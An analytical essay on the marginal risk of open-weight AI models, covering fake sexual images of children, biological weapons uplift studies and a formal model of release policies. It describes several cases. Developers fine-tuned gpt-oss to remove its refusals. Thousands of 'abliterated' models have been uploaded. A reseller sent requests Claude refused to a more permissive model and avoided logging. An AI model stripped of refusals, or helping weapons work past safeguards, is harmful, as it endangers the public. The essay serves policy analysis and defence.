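British children can ask for help through Report Remove, a confidential service that IWF runs with the helpline Childline. Counsellors support the child while analysts try to remove the image and prevent new uploads. Of the 1,894 reports the service received in 2025, 397 (about a fifth) included an image that the child believed was fake, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Another 420 such reports came in the first half of 2026, about twice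 the 2025 monthly rate. The figures rely on the child's belief and include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Some of the rise may also reflect more children knowing about the service, which would mean society is better able to notice the harm.

The service predates the open image models and is probably the best example here of absorbing a shock. But to use it, a child has to discover the image, recognise it as something she can report, and tell a stranger about it. Many children live in countries with no comparable service. Childlight found representative survey data on both online and offline abuse in only 22 of the 103 countries and areas it examined, so in most places nobody can say whether protection has arrived or how long it took.

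Families have also borne some of the burden of adapting. In July 2026 IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency advised parents not to post public pictures of their children. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms this is avoidance, and it may work. But families who follow the advice give up an ordinary pleasure because of other people's crimes, and it does nothing about pictures that a school or sports club posted years ago.

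A society can become more resilient on average even as more girls are targeted with fake sexual images. Imagine a country of one million people, including 50,000 schoolgirls, where companies use open models to reduce fraud. Each person's expected loss from fraud falls from €40 to €34 a year. Over the same period, the number of girls targeted rises from 20 to 200. Suppose, very crudely, that the harm to each girl is valued at €20,000. Fraud losses then fall by €6 million while the harm from fake images rises by €3.6 million, so the country's total losses fall although 180 more girls are targeted.

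| Invented country | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly harm per person | €40.40 | €38.00 |
| Average for schoolgirls | €48 | €114 |
| Average for everyone else | €40 | €34 |

Average harm falls by 6 per cent and 95 per cent of the population is better off, but the average harm to schoolgirls more than doubles. That average understates the harm to the 200 victims, who bear nearly all of the harm to this group. The other 49,800 girls gain slightly from the reduction in fraud.

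Money cannot undo the harm to a fourteen-year-old whose classmates have seen a fake nude picture of her, and nobody can promise her that every copy is gone. Economists sometimes argue that the winners could compensate the losers, but that works better for losses such as bank fraud, where a refund may leave the customer no worse off by the end of the month. An assessment of an image model's release should therefore report the harm to the most exposed groups separately, including how long each waited for protection. Some of the data already exists, because the IWF records the age and sex of the children in the images it assesses.

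## Biology, where defence is slow and physical

Mozilla could send its 271 repairs to Firefox users over the internet, and each extra copy cost almost nothing. Vaccines take much longer to deliver, because people have to design them, test them on volunteers, manufacture them and inject them one person at a time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but most people in the world had still not had a dose by the middle of 2021.

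A biological defence is usually slower than a software fix because it needs factories, laboratories and clinical trials as well as willing organisations. There are exceptions on both sides, since some routers are never patched and a respirator protects its wearer the same day. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out another difference: a pathogen spreads from person to person without further work by the attacker, and it can evolve to escape the treatments people develop.

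### Amodei's argument in four premises

Biology was Amodei's one example of attackers gaining more than defenders. In his July post for Anthropic, he worried that capable models might let people "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defence would take several years at best. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and supply coronavirus vaccines. He offered this as a worry for testers to investigate rather than as a finding. Written out in full, with the step about open weights that he leaves implicit, the argument has four premises:

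1. A sufficiently capable model can give would-be attackers the skill they lack.
2. They can get the materials they need.
3. Defenders need years to respond, even if they have the same model.
4. Releasing the weights gives attackers help that they could not get from hosted models or from open models that are already available.

The word "sufficiently" makes the first premise hard to refute. If a model does not help in a laboratory, Amodei can reply that it was not capable enough, and he may be right. Evidence can therefore show whether particular models are capable enough, but not whether some future model will be.

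The premise that defence is slow has the best support, although Operation Warp Speed is an imperfect example because the first vaccine took less than a year. Making enough of it and reaching everyone took years. Researchers also had a head start from years of work on related coronaviruses, and they might not have that advantage against an engineered virus. Defences that work against almost any airborne disease, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air, avoid the wait for a vaccine. But somebody has to buy and install them in advance, which takes years according to Anthropic's framework.

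The premise about materials is the least tested. An attacker who needs custom DNA normally has to order it from a company, which can check what the order contains and who placed it. Anthropic's framework asks governments to require these checks, which suggests that attackers could still find companies that don't check. A developer can't learn how easy it is to find such a company by testing a model.

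### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on whether models give people skills they lack comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory for four hours a day. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

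The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without any AI. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The providers' safety filters were off. In that respect the models were more like downloaded ones than ordinary hosted ones, but none was open-weight.

| Result | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
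|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The top row shows the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance. It shows no benefit from AI, but too few people finished to tell whether AI helped or hindered. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of beginners succeed with the internet alone, that range corresponds to between about 1.6 and 17 per cent with AI, so the models could have been a serious distraction or could have more than doubled the number who succeeded.

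Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task than those who used them less.

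These results were reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they are little evidence about those of late 2026. Participants spent most of their time with models of the Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI o3 generation, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so even downloadable models have caught up with the best the participants had. People have also had another year of practice at getting useful answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or what models could do with additional tools.

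*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that do not show up when testers examine either one alone.

The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It tested only beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can do more with the same information by pooling skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but a small improvement could still matter when they already have specialists and automated laboratories.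 The paper recommends reporting results separately for each kind of user and not comparing written tests directly with laboratory trials.

### How OpenAI attacked its own open model

OpenAI tested part of the premise about open weights before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had often reported how many dangerous requests a model refused, and such figures are still common. For example, Reflection AI says in the abstract of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam, an American open-weight model released in November, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such refusal rates describe only the version a developer releases, while a determined attacker would change the model first.

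So they simulated an attacker who is skilled at machine learning, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology problems, giving it access to a web browser.

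Wallace and colleagues compared this version with o3, a hosted OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed, and with the open-weight DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four written biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually not by much. On further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

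OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had rated o3 below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that retrained gpt-oss was also below High, and that another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests.

This is a far better test than counting refusals, and other developers of open models would do well to copy it. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, and they acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the worst those models could do. Their conclusion about marginal risk is more cautious as a result, because the existing models were probably closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest. The study also leaves unknown how dangerous the best open model of 2025 could have become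 with retraining.

The "High" threshold concerns beginners, but a beginner does not have a million dollars of computing or a team that can retrain a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should state their assumptions about the attacker, including money, knowledge and time, before they test. With open weights, however, one person can supply the skill and another the bad intentions, because a specialist can retrain the model and publish the result for a beginner to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a common label for versions whose refusals somebody has removed. Removing refusals is much easier than adding the biology training that OpenAI used, so this count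 is weak evidence of how many people have done such training.

The test also likely explains why data filtering failed in gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, a much milder step than removing the hazardous material, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Later developers have compared their own models with gpt-oss. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's new model performed at or below the level of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that an open release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Each of these decisions may have been right, but the baseline problem that Bengio and colleagues described begins this way. OpenAI justified gpt-oss by comparison with its rivals, and gpt-oss then helped to justify Meta's release. A developer that relies on comparison also needs a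 fixed limit, as OpenAI had with "High", or the accepted level of danger can rise with every release.

Fixed limits are getting harder to apply. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. A provider can restrict a hosted model while it remains unsure, but the developer of an open model has to decide once whether to release it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a regulator using the mandatory testing that Amodei wants will sometimes learn only that a model has not failed yet.

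### What Anthropic noticed in September

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases. The company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. All of them were doing research that could lead to treatments as well as weapons. They worked from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service and had hidden their location.

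The cases show a provider's safeguards working to very different degrees:

- In May, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more harmful, and the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller serving dozens of researchers.
- A scientist working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that its weakest ones had given mostly clerical help.
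- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not stop it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins met little resistance. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these projects involved new compounds that might become medicines.

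Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

This evidence shows that a provider can learn things that governments might not. One toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague, so Anthropic knew more about the project than the reports' readers would. The evidence does not show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon, or that Anthropic prevented an attack.

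Anthropic has also changed its view of its own models. It says that tests clearly placed its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. Hong and colleagues' trial included Opus 4, which is another reason not to apply the trial's results to 2026. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. Anthropic sells hosted access, so this conclusion suits its business, but the toxin cases support it, because a filter that reads one request at a time cannot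 detect what a skilled scientist plans to do with the answer.

The reseller is the part of the grant case most relevant to the dispute about open weights. When Claude would refuse a request, the reseller sent it to another company's more permissive model, and within days of the ban its operator had new accounts. The availability of other models had therefore already weakened Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether those models were open-weight. If they were hosted, their providers could have noticed the same pattern, and Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies. If the institute had run an open model on its own computers, no provider would have seen the requests.

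### Who would notice if the model were open

Other people could still notice dangerous work, though most of them would see it later and none would see as much.

| Who might notice | What they could see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts the open model | The account and possibly the requests | Sees nothing if users run their own machines |
| A funder or laboratory safety committee | The proposed experiment | Little help if the institution wants the work done |
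| A company that makes DNA to order | The order and the customer | Works only if all such companies take part |
| Police and intelligence services | Purchases, staff and informants' reports | Need a reason to look |
| Public health laboratories | An unusual outbreak | Can act only after people are infected |

A DNA company's check has an advantage over an AI provider's because it works the same way whether the customer used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. An AI provider sees the plan earlier, when it is easier to stop, but only if the planner chose that provider. Even then, the planner may avoid detection. The reseller in the grant case used an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of the conversations, and insiders in a legitimate laboratory can pass almost any identity check.

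A government that accepts open release therefore needs to spend more on the measures in the other rows of the table. It would need most of them anyway, because people will keep using the models they have already downloaded.

### What open models have added to biological defence

Defenders of open weights can point to real contributions, mostly from specialised models that learned from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text.

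DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021. The following year, Ko and colleagues at Oxford used it to help work out the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that malaria vaccine developers hope to target. In work on treatments, Hie and colleagues (2023) used open protein models from Meta to suggest improvements to seven human antibodies. They made and tested at most 20 variants of each and improved the binding of four mature antibodies up to sevenfold. Some of the new versions also worked against laboratory stand-ins for Ebola and the coronavirus.

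Liu and colleagues (2025) released METAGENE-1, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters trained on genetic material from wastewater. They designed it to help monitoring programmes detect signs of a new pathogen in sewage. A public health laboratory can run a model of this size on its own hardware, but it must first collect and sequence the sewage.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, used open-source protein design software to test whether AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the programs that DNA companies use to screen orders, and found that some could. Before publishing, the team worked with the makers of the screening programs to improve them, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Because the design software was open, the team could look for the weakness without anyone's permission.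 An attacker could have done the same, so the benefit depended on defenders finding the weakness first and on a few screening companies being willing to fix their products quickly.

These results are good evidence for releasing specialised biology models, or at least many of them. They are much weaker evidence for releasing general models such as Kimi K3, which none of these researchers needed. A general model might help a small laboratory to run the specialised ones, but the Frontier Model Forum worries about that same combination. None of these tools has removed the slow stages of defence. Hie and colleagues may have saved months of searching for better antibodies, but a company would still have to test an antibody on patients and manufacture it.

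### Defences that need money and rules

Anthropic's framework lists thirteen measures for biological resilience. Only one of them, faster development of drugs and vaccines, involves using AI models. The others include screening DNA orders, surveillance that can detect unknown pathogens as well as known ones, stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner air in hospitals and schools, and spare capacity for making vaccines. The list comes from Amodei's company, so it is not independent support for his argument. But most of the measures are standard public health proposals and would also help against a natural pandemic.

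| Defence | What it mainly needs | What wide access to models could add |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | A law that covers every supplier | Independent tests of the screening programs |
| Surveillance for new pathogens | Sampling sites, laboratories and staff | Quicker recognition of unfamiliar sequences |
| Vaccines and antibodies | Trials, factories and advance contracts | More candidates, found sooner |
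| Respirators and cleaner air | Public money and building standards | Very little |
| Oversight of risky research | Inspectors with legal powers | Very little |

A hospital can use a downloaded model to look for flaws in its own software, but it has no comparable way to protect its patients from a new virus. Although it can buy respirators and improve its ventilation, it depends on others for vaccines, early warning and the screening of DNA orders. Distributed defence helps less in biology because a government or a few large manufacturers have to provide the most valuable protections for everyone.

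That supports Amodei's view that attackers could benefit from a very capable open model sooner than defenders. It doesn't show that any open model released so far has given attackers that benefit. The most useful new evidence would come from repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, more participants and at least one group using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Governments can buy respirators without waiting for the result.

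## A formal model of who is delayed when a model is withheld

When Claude refused a biology request, the reseller in Anthropic's September report sent the request to another company's model. A rural water utility that can't get access to the strongest model probably has no such reseller. If this difference is common, withholding a model could delay defenders longer than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this concern would justify open release and when it would not.

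The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to help develop the text and code. Its formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and the baseline results follow from them. But Commey chose the input values for illustration and measured none of them, so the numbers below show how the argument works and don't estimate the effect of any real release.

### Three groups and four policies

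A laboratory has already trained an AI model that can help with both attack and protection. Three groups would use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, will look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. They may steal the weights, train their own model on the hosted one's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model.
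- Opportunistic adversaries rarely go to that trouble. They attack when a capable model is easy to get, so release mainly increases their number.
- Distributed defenders are the many small utilities, hospitals and software maintainers who protect their own systems. They can look for substitutes too, but with less money and only by legal means.

The laboratory chooses among four policies:

1. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
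2. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model now and everyone gets the weights after a set time.
3. With safeguarded open weights, it publishes at once and includes refusals that users can remove.
4. With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes at once with few refusals.

Commey ranks these policies by their total benefit to society minus the harm. The laboratory may rank them differently, because it earns the subscription income from a hosted model while other people suffer most of the misuse. A company that gives weights away to undercut a competitor also leaves others to suffer the misuse, so private incentives can produce too much release as well as too much restriction.

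### How long each group waits for a substitute

Commey models each group's search for a substitute with a single rate, λ (lambda), so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) wait about 13 months on average, and defenders (λ = 0.70) wait about 17 months.

The rates for separate routes add up. An adversary might have a rate of 0.15 for theft, 0.30 for training on a hosted model's outputs and 0.50 for foreign releases, which makes 0.95. (This split is invented.)

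The next step is to add up how much access each group has over time if the laboratory keeps control. Access today counts for more than access later. With a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35, a day of access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent of a day today. Total discounted access is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group that could use the model from the first day would have 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of use. A group that has to find a substitute gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that. The share is 73 per cent for adversaries and 67 per cent for defenders, so A is about 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an advantage of about two discounted months. In general, the advantage goes to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

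A policymaker may care more about who gains from release by a particular date. If the model has a usefulness of q to a group, release adds

q × exp(−λt)

to that group's expected capability at time t, because exp(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Release adds little for people who would have had something as good anyway. The table sets q at 1 for every group and treats the opportunists' rate as zero, since they hardly search.

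| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Supporters of open weights can point out that defenders gain more than the most dangerous attackers do, but the same reasoning implies that opportunists gain the most.

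The order of the first two rows is also easily reversed. If the AI model were 28 per cent more useful to sophisticated adversaries than to defenders, the two groups would gain equally at one year. Commey gives a case in which defenders already find substitutes faster than adversaries do, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2. Release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders, which is the usual argument for keeping a model closed.

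### The chance that a defender-first window works

Selected defenders benefit from early access only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders complete protection at a rate μ (mu), adversaries find substitutes at the rate λ, and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

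The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody wins it before the window closes.

In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. Their chance of winning a race with no time limit is 0.72, and the chance that the race finishes within one year is 0.97. The product, about 0.70, is their chance of success in a one-year window. If defenders instead need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), that chance falls to 0.11, and even an endless window could not raise it above one in nine.

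The formula leaves out several ways a real window can fail. The selected defenders may cover only some of the systems at risk, their repairs may not work, users may be slow to install them, or the model may leak. Repair can also be slow, as in Project Glasswing, where maintainers had repaired only a minority of the reported open-source flaws when a comparable open model appeared.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about such windows. They model a race over each software flaw. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, while a defender also has to get a patch tested, shipped and installed. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides a better AI model at the same time may not help the defender and can even make things worse. Giving it to the defender first does help, and in their calculations this works better than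 publishing the model immediately or keeping it from both sides.

Landolt and colleagues extend an older theory about disclosing software flaws. In the version they attribute to Arora and colleagues, the best deadline is long enough for a supplier to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. That works only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Similarly, the advantage in *The Oracle's Gambit* depends on adversaries staying one model generation behind throughout the window. Commey's λ allows for adversaries catching up on their own, which seems the safer assumption after 2026.

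### When release overtakes control

Controlled access delays sophisticated adversaries only until they find a substitute. In the simplest version of Commey's model, they still do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm they could have done with access to the model from the first day. This share rises as they find substitutes faster.

To find the point at which release becomes better, imagine first that these adversaries can never find a substitute. Release would then usually be worse than control by some amount. Divide that amount by all the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do with immediate access, and call the result θ (theta). Release overtakes control when the adversaries' rate rises above

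λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The values of θ below are invented, and ρ is still 0.35.

| θ | Threshold rate | Adversaries' average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 34 months |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 3.15 | 4 months |
| 1 or more | None | Control is better at any speed |
| 0 or less | None | Release is better at any speed |

When θ is 0.7, for example, the laboratory should keep control of the model if adversaries would need two years to find a substitute, and publish it if they would need one year.

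There is no threshold if θ is 1 or more. This can happen when opportunists would do great damage, or when release risks an irreversible loss. Control is then better even if every hostile state already has an equivalent model, because it still stops everyone else. So evidence that China or a criminal group can match a model is never enough by itself to justify publishing it. There is also no threshold if the benefits of release are so large that it would be better even if adversaries had no substitutes.

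### What decides the baseline ranking

Commey compares all four policies using a more complicated version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. The totals in the last column are Commey's, rounded to two decimals. The other columns are calculated here from the preprint's formulas and baseline values. The units have no meaning outside the model.

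| Policy | Broad benefits | Continuing harm | Irreversible loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.96 |

The defender-first window ranks highest, narrowly ahead of safeguarded release. A five-month window, about as long as Glasswing's partners had before a comparable open model appeared, would score −1.11, almost the same as publishing immediately.

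Safeguarded release and controlled access lead to almost the same continuing harm. Release scores higher overall because of its broad benefits, which include privacy, competition, local control and services that keep running when a provider fails. Some of these contribute to resilience, but Commey simply assumes that the broad benefits are worth more than four times as much under safeguarded release as under control. If all four policies had the same broad benefits as control and nothing else changed, control would come first, and the best window of up to two years would score −1.57. This baseline therefore gives little support to the claim that release reduces attacks and their damage.

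In the comparison of harm, Commey also sets the defensive reach of open release at 1.00, compared with 0.18 for controlled access. The baseline generously assumes that defenders can use a published model effectively on the day it comes out, but real defenders first have to obtain hardware and staff. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and few small utilities own even one. By the preprint's formulas, if defenders needed six months to put the model to use and sophisticated adversaries needed no time, safeguarded release would fall from −1.11 to about −1.46, roughly the same as control. Commey tests delays like this separately and also finds that release becomes less attractive when defenders are slower to use the model.

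Removable safeguards can still be useful, as a comparison of the two open-weight policies shows. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13 per cent. Minimally restricted release is better only if the inconvenience to legitimate users outweighs the misuse that the safeguards deter. But Commey's formal model holds deterrence fixed, while in practice opportunists can download copies from which someone has already removed the refusals.

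### Results over 2,048 settings

To see how much the ranking depends on the baseline, Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. In the first version of the preprint, safeguarded open weights came first in 43.8 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 32.1 per cent, controlled access in 15.9 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 8.2 per cent. In an October revision, which also varies the broad benefits, the corresponding shares were 43.6, 31.3, 18.3 and 6.8 per cent.

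A result of 44 per cent means that safeguarded release won in 44 per cent of the cases Commey chose to examine. It is not a probability, because nobody knows whether the cases are equally likely. The results also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In the first version, narrower ranges cut control's share to about 6 per cent and wider ranges raised it to 30 per cent, while the share for minimally restricted weights went from 0.6 to 16.6 per cent.

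How the shares change is more informative than how large they are. Controlled access won less than 1 per cent of cases in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 26 per cent in the quarter with the slowest adversary substitution to 11 per cent in the quarter with the fastest. Safeguarded release won 28 per cent of cases when extra defenders added little protection and 59 per cent when they added a lot. A regulator with money for only one study might therefore learn more from counting casual attackers than from investigating how quickly states copy models, though this too depends on the ranges.

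### Where the model is weakest

Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. But when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders got it on the same day. In the invented split above, foreign releases accounted for more than half of the adversaries' rate. If most of those releases are open, defenders benefit from them too, and adversaries have an advantage only through theft, covert purchases and their own development. Commey's model could therefore exaggerate the gap between the two groups when there is a steady supply of foreign open models, which is also the situation that makes withholding look futile.

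The constant rate is also unrealistic because it makes an adversary as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the twentieth, whereas open models tend to catch up after a lag. If adversaries always needed exactly six months, defenders working at the baseline speed would have a 71 per cent chance of finishing in time. With a constant rate and the same six-month average, their chance in a one-year window is only 55 per cent, because some adversaries find a substitute in the first few weeks. The formula is therefore probably too pessimistic about short windows when the next open model is still months away.

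The formal model assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none. In July 2026, open models were much closer to the frontier at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, so one rate can't describe both. Commey accepts that adequacy depends on the task, so an analyst would need a separate calculation for each task.

The model's most serious weakness is how it treats catastrophe. It uses a single number for all losses that persist because released weights can't be recalled. That number is 0.38 for safeguarded release, and raising it to 0.73 would make control and release come out equal. Nobody can say whether a small chance of an engineered pandemic is worth 0.38, 0.73 or 50 of these units. Commey acknowledges that the model takes such costs as given. This may be tolerable for cybersecurity, but in biology the answer depends mostly on a number the analyst has to make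 up.

### Older theories of attack and defence

Researchers had already discussed most of these quantities, without Commey's formulas, during the dispute over the release of GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of this text generator, then published the model in stages. People on both sides borrowed their arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020).

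They argue that publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". A state laboratory may be above it and a casual criminal below it, but publishing finished weights instead of a research paper brings many more casual criminals into the zone. Defenders gain if they didn't already have the knowledge, an effective protection exists, and they can spread it cheaply.

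Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a supplier can write a patch and send it to everyone. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits instead. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the wider benefits of publication, which might still outweigh the loss in security, as in Commey's baseline.

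Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about whether to count rival releases. Commey includes a competitor's future model in λ, so an expected release elsewhere weakens the case for withholding a model. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave such releases out and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That avoids the moving baseline that Bengio and colleagues described, in which each new set of weights raises Commey's λ for the next decision. I think Commey's approach is right for a single American company that can't influence what Chinese laboratories publish. A government writing a rule for many companies should follow Shevlane and Dafoe, at least for the companies the rule covers.

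In an earlier paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable. They consider a program with N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, an average of A × (N − D)/N flaws are known only to the attackers. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

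| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws known only to attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because it leaves fewer flaws that only attackers have found. An open model that makes everyone better at finding flaws could therefore make neglected software less safe, while helping to protect software that defenders have nearly finished checking. If the tools lead both sides to the same flaws, as Anthropic's reports of repeated discoveries suggest, defenders benefit sooner.

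The formula is too optimistic because it counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. If each side finds 90 flaws and defenders patch 12 per cent of theirs, attackers can still use about 80.

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect defence to catch up everywhere. It can catch up if defenders can eventually cover every route an attacker might take and if full cover stops an attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits on the target. Biology may not meet them either. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, and extra effort does not guarantee protection against them.

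### What someone would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured. The second column suggests where evidence on each might come from.

| Unmeasured quantity | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Time that sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route | Intelligence and criminal investigations that record which models attackers used, and from what date |
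| Time and money that different defenders need to get a substitute they may legally use | Repeated surveys of utilities, hospitals and software maintainers |
| Time from access to tested protection that is in use | Dates on which defenders got a model, finished a patch and installed it |
| Number of attackers who act only because a model is freely available, and the harm they do | Police and victim reports that identify the model, compared with earlier periods |
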